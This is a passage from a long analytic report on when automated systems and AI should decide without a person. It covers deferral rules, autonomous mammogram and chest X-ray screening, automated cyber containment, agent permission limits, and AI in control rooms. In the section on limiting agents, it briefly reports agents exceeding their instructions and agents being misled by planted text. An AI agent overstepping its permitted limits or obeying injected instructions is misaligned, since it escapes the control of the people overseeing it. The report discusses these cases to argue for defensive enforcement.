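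A treaty on autonomous weapons might not close the gap either. In November 2026, countries at a UN conference were considering whether to begin negotiating one. Bot Mutiny, citing an article in The Intercept, reports that the definition they were using requires a single system to both select and strike a target, so Maven would fall outside it.

A short rule for systems that recommend targets could require a record, for each approved target, of the date of the newest independent evidence about the site, how long the reviewer spent on the target, and whether a specialist in civilian harm had looked at it. Commanders could also plant out-of-date entries in exercises and count how many the reviewers reject. In Minab, recording the date of the evidence might have been enough if someone had been required to stop when it was years old.

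## Letting the system decide without a person

Maven requires a person to approve each target, but many civilian systems decide alone, and their decisions take effect before anyone has looked at the case. Some of these decisions close the case, so nobody reviews it afterwards. Others trigger an action, such as blocking a payment or disconnecting a computer.

Closing alerts is far more common, and easy to overlook because nothing seems to happen. The simplified centre's filter closes 99% of alerts before they reach the queue, so software makes nearly all of the centre's decisions alone, even though the centre could truthfully tell its board that an analyst decides on every alert in the queue. Alerts that expire unread at the end of a shift are effectively closed too, though nobody would call that a decision.

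Wrongly closed alerts are also harder to notice than wrong actions. An employee whose account is wrongly locked rings the help desk within minutes, but nobody complains when software wrongly closes an alert about a stolen account, so the organisation has to look for such errors. However, a wrong action does harm immediately, while another alert from the same event can often make up for a wrong closure, as nearly always happened at Sophos.

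An organisation can find out what it has already automated by tracing a few hundred cases from the raw data onwards and marking every point where a case ends without a person having seen it.

### Handing over the uncertain cases

A system need not decide every case. Deferral means that it hands a case to a person because it is not sure enough. The classic rule comes from the engineer C. K. Chow, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let q be the probability that the machine's best answer is right, E the cost of an error and c the cost of handing the case over. Deciding alone has an expected cost of (1 − q) × E, so the machine should hand over when:

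(1 − q) × E > c, which means q < 1 − c ÷ E

If a review costs $20 and an error costs $1,000, the machine should decide alone only when its answer is at least 98% likely to be right. Chow also showed that the more cases the machine hands over, the fewer errors each additional one removes.

Chow's rule treats a handed-over case as a fixed cost, whoever receives it. But people make mistakes too, and often on the same cases. Later systems therefore learn when to hand over, as Mozannar and Sontag proposed in 2020. Their training data include what a person decided in each past case as well as the correct answer, so the model can learn where people do better. If m is the machine's chance of error on a case and h the person's, the machine should hand over when:

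(m − h) × E > c

Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of being wrong, and under Chow's rule the case would go to the analyst. If the analyst has a 9% chance of being wrong on such cases, the review costs $20 but saves only $10 on average. If the analyst's chance of error is 2%, the review saves $80 on average.

The data is hard to get. An organisation needs cases where it knows both what its staff decided and what was true, and it needs new cases when the staff change.

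Deferral also fails if the machine's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the human participants' majority answer was correct on 49.9%. Rules that used confidence to choose between the two answers reached only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule could have reached about 78%.

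A deferral rule would first send people the questions on which the AI is least confident. On those questions, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people working without help were right 28.4% of the time, so handing them all to people would have lowered accuracy. The participants were recruited from an online panel, and experienced analysts would probably do better in their own field. But cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people, so an organisation should measure its staff's accuracy on the deferred cases rather than on average ones.

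Someone also has to be available to receive the case. The designers should specify what happens if nobody responds within a set time, because otherwise the system has in effect decided to do nothing.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

The best trial of autonomous closing is AITIC, which took place in the breast screening programme of Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. The Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) carries the abstract, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the detailed counts. Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to the images of 31,301 women:

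- **Standard reading:** two radiologists read every examination without AI.
- **AI strategy:** Transpara 1.7 gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal with no further reading. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
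| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% less reading and found 15.2% more cancers. It also recalled 14.8% more women (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The researchers had allowed a rise of 5%, so the strategy failed the non-inferiority test on recalls, though it passed on cancers. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* wrongly reports that it passed on recalls too. The counts imply that about 190 more healthy women were recalled for the 30 extra cancers found, or six to seven per cancer.

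In this paired design, every woman serves as her own comparison. Differences between groups of women cannot distort the result, so the trial could be much smaller than MASAI. Both strategies found 174 of the cancers, so the comparison depends on the other 78, of which the AI strategy alone found 54 and standard reading alone found 24.

However, the AI strategy changed two things at once. The AI closed low-risk examinations without a radiologist, and radiologists read the rest with AI. All 54 extra cancers must have come from the examinations that radiologists read, since closing an examination cannot detect a cancer. Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, the AI had closed 11 as low risk, and radiologists had seen the other 13 but not recalled the women. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara,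 compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it, but the fair comparison is 24 to 54.

If two people had also read the low-risk examinations, the AI strategy would presumably have found 239 cancers instead of 228. Closing those examinations without a person therefore saved 39,834 readings but missed 11 cancers, which is about 3,600 readings saved per cancer missed. At a minute per reading, that is 60 hours of a radiologist's time. A programme with enough radiologists might well spend that time to find one more cancer, but one with a long backlog might find more cancers by using it elsewhere.

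A compromise is to keep one human reader, as MASAI did for its low-risk examinations. This looks sensible because a single reader would have caught about six of the 11 cancers, given that only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer in 10 of the 11 cases.

The results also differed by type of machine. Nine of the 11 cancers in closed examinations were in women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional X-ray, rather than an ordinary digital mammogram. That is about one cancer for every 1,000 closed tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one for every 5,400 closed mammograms. Almost all the extra cancers the AI strategy detected were on ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, but a clinic that uses tomosynthesis should be wary of relying on the overall result.

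AITIC does not establish the total number of missed cancers. The 11 it counted are only those that at least one radiologist noticed at the time, and there may have been others that everyone overlooked. Interval cancers would normally reveal some of these, but in a paired trial they cannot show which strategy is safer. When one strategy found a cancer, the woman was treated, so that cancer could not surface later and count against the other strategy. Follow-up could still show how many women with closed examinations went on to develop cancer, which would be well worth knowing.

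Radiologists also read every image under the standard strategy, so no woman's care depended on the AI's decision to close a case. The trial covered one hospital district and one manufacturer's X-ray machines, and it excluded women with breast implants or symptoms, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. In September 2026 its Berlin competitor Vara announced the first CE mark (the certificate needed to sell a device in the European Union) for software that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. The certificate covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram the AI does not classify as clearly normal.

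The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that in PRAIM, the study Vara cites as its foundation, radiologists read the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, so the study didn't test the AI working alone. The certificate may still be justified, since the assessors may have seen unpublished data. A screening programme should ask for those data before letting the AI clear mammograms without a radiologist. Vara itself doesn't expect programmes to do this immediately.

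### Chest X-rays reported as normal by AI

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has a CE mark that certifies it in Europe to report chest X-rays with no abnormality without a person. Before a hospital starts using it, Oxipit runs the software on up to a couple of years of the hospital's past X-rays and reports to see what share it could clear with high certainty. The company estimates that this would be 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

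There is a lot of evidence, but it is uneven. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, pooled 11 studies and found a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%. The confidence interval for specificity ran from 53.0% to 99.7%. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low but still concluded that the technology is ready for clinical use.

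Their main workload figure, that AI could sort 42.3% of X-rays on its own, is not very informative. They call it a weighted average, but it matches a simple average, in which a set of 810 images counts as much as a set of 1.3 million. In the study with the highest share, the AI cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays in India but missed a third of the abnormal ones. Only 0.3% were abnormal, so clearing nearly all of them looked very accurate.

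The reviewers give special weight to their own study of 575,549 X-rays in Moscow, which reports a sensitivity of 99.9% and no false alarms. These numbers are hard to believe because they imply that 45% of the X-rays were abnormal, while the review puts the usual share at 1% to 20%. The study probably counted every X-ray the AI left for radiologists as abnormal. If 10% were truly abnormal, the sensitivity would be about 99.5%, which is still good, but the AI would have cleared only about 61% of the normal X-rays. The more useful result is that the AI was wrong about 290 of the 315,491 X-rays it cleared, or roughly one in 1,090.

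Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) report a similar trade-off in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Systems set to catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays have correctly identified only 28% to 67% of normal ones, so people would still have to read at least a third of the normal X-rays. Automating the rest may be enough to help in Britain, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report.

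British hospitals cannot yet let AI decide without a person, because the rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign each report. In the United States, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America once asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hold off on a path to approval for autonomous AI, as Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. According to ACR, FDA guidance from January 2026 keeps any software that makes diagnostic recommendations from medical images under the agency's oversight.

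Radiologists remain divided over whether AI should interpret chest X-rays entirely alone. In an informal poll reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% thought it was not ready to. One objection reported there is that 15% to 20% of AI-written reports contain invented or unsupported statements. Such errors matter for software that describes what is wrong with a patient, but much less for a classifier that can only issue a standard "no abnormality" report. Human reports also contain errors. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a study in which raters judged that 18.5% of AI reports and 17.8% of radiologists' reports missed findings.

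Nash and colleagues raise objections that also apply to classifiers. Specialists don't agree on what counts as a normal chest X-ray. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a scan even if the X-ray is normal, but software given only the image has no information about the patient's history or symptoms. Radiologists who see only difficult cases may tire faster and start to see disease too readily, and trainees need normal images to learn from.

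Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has cleared. This would reveal some of the AI's errors and keep radiologists used to normal images, and it could also supply teaching cases. The selection has to be reasonably large, because at the Moscow error rate, a hospital that rechecked 50 cleared X-rays a day would find one mistake about every three weeks.

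### When to act without waiting

When a system can act on the world, the choice is between acting now and waiting for a person. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, B the cost of acting wrongly and D the damage done while waiting. If the system acts at once, it risks paying B for nothing, an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. If it waits, the expected cost is p × D. It should act at once when:

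p × D > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B ÷ (B + D)

With D at $50,000, the cut-off is 9% if a wrong action costs $5,000 and 99% if it costs $5 million.

The evidence needed for the two actions differs even more than those percentages suggest. One alert in 10,000 at the simplified centre is real. Evidence has to multiply those odds by about 1,000 to reach a probability of 9%, and by about a million to reach 99%. An alarm from the centre's filter, with its 97% sensitivity and 99% specificity, multiplies them by only 97, so it doesn't justify either action by itself.

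The cost of a wrong action depends mostly on how fast someone can undo it. Suppose that disconnecting a server costs $100,000 an hour. If staff can reconnect it in three minutes, a wrong disconnection costs $5,000. If they need 50 hours to restart everything that depended on it, the same mistake costs $5 million. Making the action easier to undo may therefore be cheaper than making the detector a thousand times better.

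D is only the damage done during the wait, not the cost of the whole attack. If the $50,000 builds up evenly over 200 minutes, an analyst who responds in ten minutes reduces D to $2,500, which raises the cut-off for the $5,000 action from 9% to 67%. A centre with analysts on duty only by day could reasonably let its software act on weaker evidence at night.

The rule assumes that acting stops the damage and that the person who would otherwise decide gets it right. It also needs calibrated probabilities, which are hard to establish when they are close to 100%. By the rule of three, a centre would need about 300 correct actions in a row to show that fewer than 1% are mistaken. Few centres will have 300 cases for an action that could cost $5 million, so a person should normally make that decision.

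### Containing a cyberattack automatically

Security software already blocks outside addresses, quarantines files, ends login sessions, disables accounts and cuts individual computers off from the network without asking anyone. Using invented but plausible costs, and keeping D at $50,000, the rule gives these cut-offs:

| Action | Cost if wrong | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address for an hour | $50 | 0.1% |
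| Cut one laptop off for an afternoon | $500 | 1% |
| Disable a manager's account for a day | $5,000 | 9% |
| Disable the account that runs a payment service | $50,000 | 50% |
| Disconnect a hospital's records server for days | $5 million | 99% |

In practice D varies from machine to machine too. If the action controls physical equipment, B may include injuries.

The case for automatic containment is that attackers move quickly. The Illinois attacker was probing other machines within minutes, but the server stayed connected for hours. The security company CrowdStrike reported in its *2025 Global Threat Report* that intruders took an average of 48 minutes to move from first access to another machine, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. An analyst who responds in ten minutes would act before the average intruder moved, but not before the fastest did.

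This argument supports automating only the first step of the response. Once software has cut a laptop off from the network, the attacker can't use it to reach other machines, and people have time to investigate and clean up. The software can keep one connection open to the security team's console so that an analyst can inspect the laptop and reconnect it remotely. It can also lift the block after an hour unless an analyst confirms it, which limits the disruption if nobody is paying attention.

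Automated blocking is often wrong. The Illinois router's mistakes were tolerable because blocking one outside address rarely hurts anyone, but a similar error rate in blocking servers would be disastrous.

An automated system can also repeat one mistake on thousands of machines. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook an essential Windows XP file for a virus and quarantined it. Affected computers, including some in hospitals and police departments, kept restarting. One wrong quarantine would have done little harm, but the same update caused the error on all of these machines. A limit on how many machines the software could act on in an hour would have contained the damage.

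An attacker may cause wrong blocks on purpose, for example by making harmful traffic appear to come from a supplier's address so that the defender cuts off the supplier. A centre should therefore keep a list of addresses, accounts and machines that software may never block without a person's approval. It should review the list regularly, because attackers would benefit from being on it.

### Staged release: prescriptions in Utah

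An organisation that wants a system to act alone can remove human approval gradually. Utah began a pilot of this kind on 5 October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. An AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Oversight loosens in three stages:

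| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| From 501 | Reviews a weekly sample |

Acne is a good place to start because B is low. A patient can usually stop using a cream that doesn't suit them. The more serious error might be to treat something else as acne. The AI would then have decided both the diagnosis and the treatment, and the patient might not see a doctor for months.

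Physicians who review the first 100 patients can find frequent mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. If they find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100 and a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500. These figures assume that the physicians catch every error in the cases they review, and the evidence on automation bias gives little reason to expect that.

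The reported stages depend on the number of patients. A stricter plan would also set an error rate that the AI must stay below to advance, and one that would send it back a stage. The size of the weekly sample also matters, because at 20 cases a week, physicians would need 15 weeks to review 300 cases, the number needed to show an error rate below 1% if they found no errors.

A security centre could copy the scheme but apply it separately to each kind of action, because a hundred correct decisions to block outside addresses provide very little evidence about whether the software should disable accounts.

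### Limiting what an agent can do

Because an agent chooses its own steps, an organisation has to decide which ones it can take at all. An agent that investigates alerts might have these permissions:

- It can read the logs but not change or delete them.
- It can cut off laptops, but not servers or anything on the protected list.
- It can cut off at most five laptops an hour, and each block ends after an hour unless an analyst confirms it.
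- It cannot create accounts, change its own permissions or switch off monitoring.
- It can ask an analyst to do anything else.

If each wrong block costs $500, this agent's mistaken blocks can cost the centre at most $2,500 an hour. That limit holds even if the agent's probabilities are badly wrong or an attacker has misled it, whereas the rule for acting at once depends on accurate probabilities.

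These limits need to be enforced by separate software that checks each request and that the agent cannot alter, because an agent may not keep to limits written only in its instructions. In October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents had exceeded their instructions. An attacker can also mislead an agent with planted text, as in Canale's simulation. The limits should cover the agent's account and network connection as well as its list of tools, because an agent that searches logs and files may find someone else's password.

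If tight limits make an agent ask for permission constantly, it saves little time and trains analysts to click "approve". When analysts grant nearly every request of one kind and the action is easy to undo, the centre should consider letting the agent do it alone. A long run of approvals is a weaker reason when the action is hard to undo, because it may only mean that the analysts have stopped checking.

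## Connecting the analysis to physical equipment

Disconnecting a laptop from the network may inconvenience one person for a few hours. Software that opens a circuit breaker, closes a valve or redirects an aircraft controls the movement of energy, chemicals or people, and reversing the command may not undo the damage. Engineers call the computers that monitor and control physical equipment operational technology.

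Operators may have only minutes to act. In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power stations in Texas, and the grid's frequency dropped. If it had stayed low for nine minutes, more generators would have disconnected to avoid damage. The operators restored the balance between supply and demand by cutting off customers, with 4 minutes and 37 seconds left.

Errors also spread through connected equipment. In August 2003 the alarm software at an Ohio power company failed, and the operators did not notice for more than an hour. Power lines went out of service one after another, each shifting its load onto the rest, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that failures in electricity and communications often spread to other infrastructure.

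The rule for acting at once compares acting with waiting, but a physical process keeps running while people decide. Its designers therefore need to define a safe state, a condition in which the equipment can stay without hurting anyone:

| Equipment | Usual safe state | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Stopped | Passengers may be stuck in a tunnel |
| Refinery unit | Shut down, with the pressure released | The shutdown itself sends large flows through the relief pipes |
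| Power grid | Running, with some customers cut off if necessary | Some of those customers may depend on medical equipment |
| Aircraft in flight | Flying at a safe distance from other aircraft | Fuel runs out |

An emergency stop is a good last resort for an AI that controls a train. A grid or an aircraft has no equivalent, so something has to keep controlling it when the AI fails.

### Alarm floods

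A control-room operator watches a process on screens, adjusts it and responds to alarms. Most alerts in a security centre are harmless, but in a control room one real fault may set off hundreds of alarms, most of them correct, because it disturbs everything connected to it. The operator has to work out which alarm points to the cause. A common definition of an alarm flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator.

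The best-known case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant that morning. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports in its summary *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that afterwards a valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The operators kept pumping liquid in. Hours later the liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, a pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable material escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

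In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is about 125 alarms per operator every ten minutes, more than 12 times the rate that counts as an alarm flood.

Software that sorted those alarms probably would not have helped much by then. HSE also blames screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An AI that relied on the valve's signal would have made the same mistake as the operators. Simply subtracting the liquid coming out of the vessel from the liquid going in would have revealed the blockage. A warning based on that calculation during the morning would have helped far more than a better-sorted list of alarms in the last 11 minutes.

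The Ohio blackout is a reason to be cautious about removing alarms. When software hides most of them, a quiet screen can mean that all is well or that the filter has broken. The filter should therefore send a regular signal that it is working, and operators should be able to bring up the full list of alarms.

### What AI does in control rooms

*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found no explicit examples of generative AI in operational technology and only limited use of older kinds of AI. Its sources were mostly US government reports, which often didn't specify the kind of AI or whether anyone was already using it.

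Grid operators have since made progress, mainly with systems that give advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes using machine learning to make forecasts more accurate and to give operators real-time recommendations. Forecasting is the safer use, because operators can compare each forecast with what happens and learn how far to trust the forecasts.

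Several projects use language models to handle alarms. EPRI (2026), a US research institute for the power industry, offers a free test version of aLLarMa, an assistant that ranks alarms, summarises them and answers questions in plain English. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an alarm dashboard from a US national laboratory that runs its AI model on the control room's own computers, so the data can stay in the building. A control room that tries either tool should replay past emergencies and count how often the tool put the alarm that mattered far down the list.

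California's grid operator, CAISO, set out in 2025 to pilot software that reads outage reports for its engineers. The software comes from OATI, which sells systems to grid operators. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a 2026 panel the company held with CAISO and two research institutes on what is "actually running in a control room today". A vendor has good reason to present pilots as deployments, so a buyer should ask how many shifts have used the tool and how operators did the work before.

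Evidence for other sectors is more limited. Germany's national railway, Deutsche Bahn, has given dispatchers on some suburban lines an AI that recommends how to reroute or reorder delayed trains. In air traffic control, the British company NATS and its research partners have trained AI agents to direct simulated aircraft in a digital copy of English airspace. AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union, tests AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, also in simulators. In the water sector, Crichton and colleagues found no current or near-term uses of AI in control systems, but their government sources were old and lacked detail.

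AI controls some industrial equipment directly rather than only advising operators. In 2022 software from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that operators had set by hand. The plant adopted it for routine use in 2023. Running one well-understood column with ordinary safety equipment around it is a much more limited task than running a national grid.

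Driverless metros, many of which have run for decades, don't contradict this, because they rely on conventional programmed automation and closed tracks, not on a model that learned from data.

### Protective designs

Plants can limit the harm from a wrong or hijacked AI in four main ways, all of which appear in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries.

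**Data flows only outward.** The plant sends readings to an AI on another network, and the AI has no standing connection back. The strictest version is a data diode, which has a light source at the plant's end of a fibre and only a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back to the plant. An attacker who takes over the AI then cannot use it to reach the valves.

This design prevents the AI from controlling equipment, so it can only make recommendations for people to carry out. It does not protect them from bad advice. If the plant's operators want the AI to control equipment, it must run inside the plant's network or have access from outside, which removes most of the protection.

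As with a security agent, separate software enforces fixed limits on the AI's actions. Suppose an AI may set a valve anywhere from 30% to 70% open and move it by at most 2 percentage points a minute. A wrong command can then shift the valve by only 10 points in five minutes, which gives an operator time to notice. Google has used this approach since 2018 for AI that controls cooling in some of its data centres. The local control system checks the AI's instructions against limits the operators have set, and the operators can take over at any time.

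Limits on single commands can miss dangerous combinations. An open inlet and a shut outlet are each normal, but together they filled the vessel at Milford Haven. The check should therefore calculate the state the plant would be in after the command. Grid operators do something similar when they test whether the network could keep running after losing any one line or generator.

An **independent safety system** is a simple device with its own sensor that shuts the process down when, for example, the pressure passes a set value. The AI cannot change that value or switch the device off. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report that covers such non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment.

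Suppose the normal controls let the pressure become dangerous once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. An accident then happens about once in 1,000 years. If an AI takes over the controls and causes dangerous pressure once a year, an accident happens about once in 100 years, so the quality of the AI matters even with a good safety system.

The safety system's independence matters just as much. Suppose again that a dangerous event happens once every ten years, but that one in ten of these events comes from a faulty sensor that the safety system also uses. The safety system misses all of those, which causes an accident about once in 100 years, and its other failures bring the rate to about once in 90 years.

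Power grids have a large-scale version of this device. When the frequency falls below a set value, relays cut off blocks of customers without human approval. Sharma and Pursiainen would allow full automation for balancing a grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow. That is a good argument for automation, but not necessarily for AI, because a relay with a fixed setting is fast enough and engineers can test it thoroughly.

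**Fallback to manual control.** If the AI fails, operators or older automation take over. CISA recommends that plants set thresholds in advance for switching back, such as a minimum level of AI performance. The fallback works only if the older automation still functions and the operators can still do the job.

### Operators who are out of practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why manual fallback tends to fail. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. Those are the hardest cases, and the operators now get less practice.

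Suppose a plant has five crews and needs manual control 40 times a year, so each crew takes control about eight times. If AI cuts the total to two a year, each crew will take control about once every two and a half years, probably in an emergency.

Someone who takes over from a failed AI may be out of practice and may also not know what is going on. In the older automation experiments, people with more automation tended to have a poorer grasp of the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but a person taking over from a failed AI has no such period. Evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills is mixed, but this part of Bainbridge's argument would hold even if skills did not fade.

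Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens a valve further, and the flow stays normal until the valve is fully open. The operator then takes over a process that is already close to its limit. A display of how far the valve is open would reveal the problem earlier than a display of the flow.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training, because operators rarely have to step in. She suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or using a simulator where that is impractical. In a simulator, however, operators can practise only for faults that somebody has thought of. CISA adds that operators should learn to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

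A plant can test its manual fallback by switching the AI off on an ordinary day, without warning the crew, and measuring how long they take to regain stable control. If they need 20 minutes and the process can become dangerous in 10, the plant can't rely on manual control as a fallback.

### The false earthquake warning of December 2025

Some hazards leave no time to involve a person. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, detects earthquakes on the West Coast and warns people seconds before the shaking arrives. Shortly after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Lin's *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada* reports that phones sounded as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area.

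USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation of the false alert. The system misread data from five measuring stations as one earthquake. Three of the stations produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres. The fourth had a broken instrument, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were not sufficient.

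ShakeAlert appears not to have used machine learning. The Southern California Seismic Network's *Overview of ShakeAlert EEW Algorithms and EEW Operations at Caltech* describes a system that estimates magnitude with formulas fitted to past earthquakes, matches the pattern of shaking against stored templates, and publishes a warning mainly if the magnitude and location meet fixed criteria. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1303* nevertheless lists ShakeAlert as the "alleged implicated AI system". Anyone who uses that database to count AI failures should check what kind of software each case involved.

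The case is still relevant to AI because any system that combines sensors can make the same mistake of treating their readings as independent. Three of the five stations shared a fault. Suppose each station has a one in 1,000 chance of a false reading at any given moment. If the stations were independent, the chance of all five being wrong together would be one in 10¹⁵. If one fault can affect three of them at once, and is as likely as a fault at a single station, the chance is one in 10⁹, a million times higher. A better algorithm would have had the same weakness if it also assumed independence.

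Waiting for more stations to detect shaking would prevent some false alarms, but it would shorten the warning. The damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so each extra second adds about 3.5 kilometres to the radius of the area that gets no warning. USGS says it is changing how the software handles false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast.

ShakeAlert's record suggests that accepting a few false alarms is reasonable. Its operations lead told KQED that this was the first "through and through false alert delivery" caused by something in the field. Lin recounts two other misfires. In 2021 the system overestimated a magnitude 4.7 earthquake as a 6, and in 2023 a phone app sounded a drill at 3:19 a.m. because someone had scheduled it in Greenwich time. A false warning makes people take cover for a minute and automatically slows trains on the Bay Area's BART network,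 both of which are minor disruptions. The same signal would not justify automatically shutting down a refinery unless local sensors confirmed the shaking.

### What the security agencies recommend

CISA and its partners organise their advice under four principles: understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. They see language models being used mainly in business networks, and predictive machine learning closer to the equipment.

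For AI that controls equipment, the guidance recommends limiting what it does without a person involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice. Several of its other recommendations are easy to put into a contract:

- The vendor discloses any AI in its equipment and where the model runs.
- The operator can switch AI features off.
- The equipment can work without a constant internet connection.
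- The logs record the AI's actions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them apart from a person's.

The guidance also tells plant operators to ask whether an established technology would do the job. Its worked example is an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, a sensible first project because people have weeks to check each prediction. However, the only risk listed in the example is replacing equipment too early. It does not mention a generator failing without a warning, and its measures of success are downtime, cost and equipment effectiveness. A plant that copies the example should also count failures the AI did not predict.

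The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical limit on how much an AI may control. It is most useful as a list of questions for vendors and engineers.

### Levels of autonomy in aviation and on the grid

The European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, sorts AI into four levels by its relationship with the person using it. The examples in this table are illustrations from air traffic control:

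| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts old radar records |
| 1 | Assists a person | Suggests a new heading to the controller |
| 2 | Works in a team with a person, and can decide under that person's oversight | Sends the heading to the aircraft while the controller watches |
| 3 | Works with the person at a distance or absent | Directs a block of airspace with no controller present |

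EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to build the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA has so far explored Level 3 only in a draft concept paper.

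The step from Level 1 to Level 2 deserves the most scrutiny. At Level 1 nothing happens until the controller acts, but at Level 2 EASA allows systems that "automatically take decisions under human oversight". Safety then partly depends on whether the controller notices a bad decision in time. Bainbridge's argument applies directly here, and a regulator could require measurements of takeover times before approving such a system.

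NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires grid operators to fill their real-time positions with staff who hold a NERC certificate. This standard, PER-003, does not specify how much of the work software may do, so a control room could meet it with certified staff who accept every recommendation the software makes. NERC's standards also require relays that automatically cut off customers when the grid's frequency falls, so fully automatic action is already compulsory where the device is simple and people would be too slow.

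## Watching the system once it is running

A test shows how a system performs at the time of the test. Afterwards the equipment changes, attackers change their habits and experienced staff leave, so somebody with the power to correct or stop the system has to keep checking it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide this work into three layers. In real-time oversight, people check single outputs and correct wrong ones before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people look across many cases for patterns that no single case would reveal. In compliance oversight, they check that the organisation keeps to the law, its contracts and the system's approved use. One of their examples is a hospital whose AI flags bleeding and other urgent findings in CT scans of the head:

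| Layer | Who does it | What they watch | How often | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | Disagreements between the AI and the images | Every scan | Override the AI's output or stop displaying it |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, the safety team and the system's designers | Alert rates, overrides, error reports, processing times | Weekly or monthly, and after an incident or update | Restrict or suspend the AI, or require retraining |
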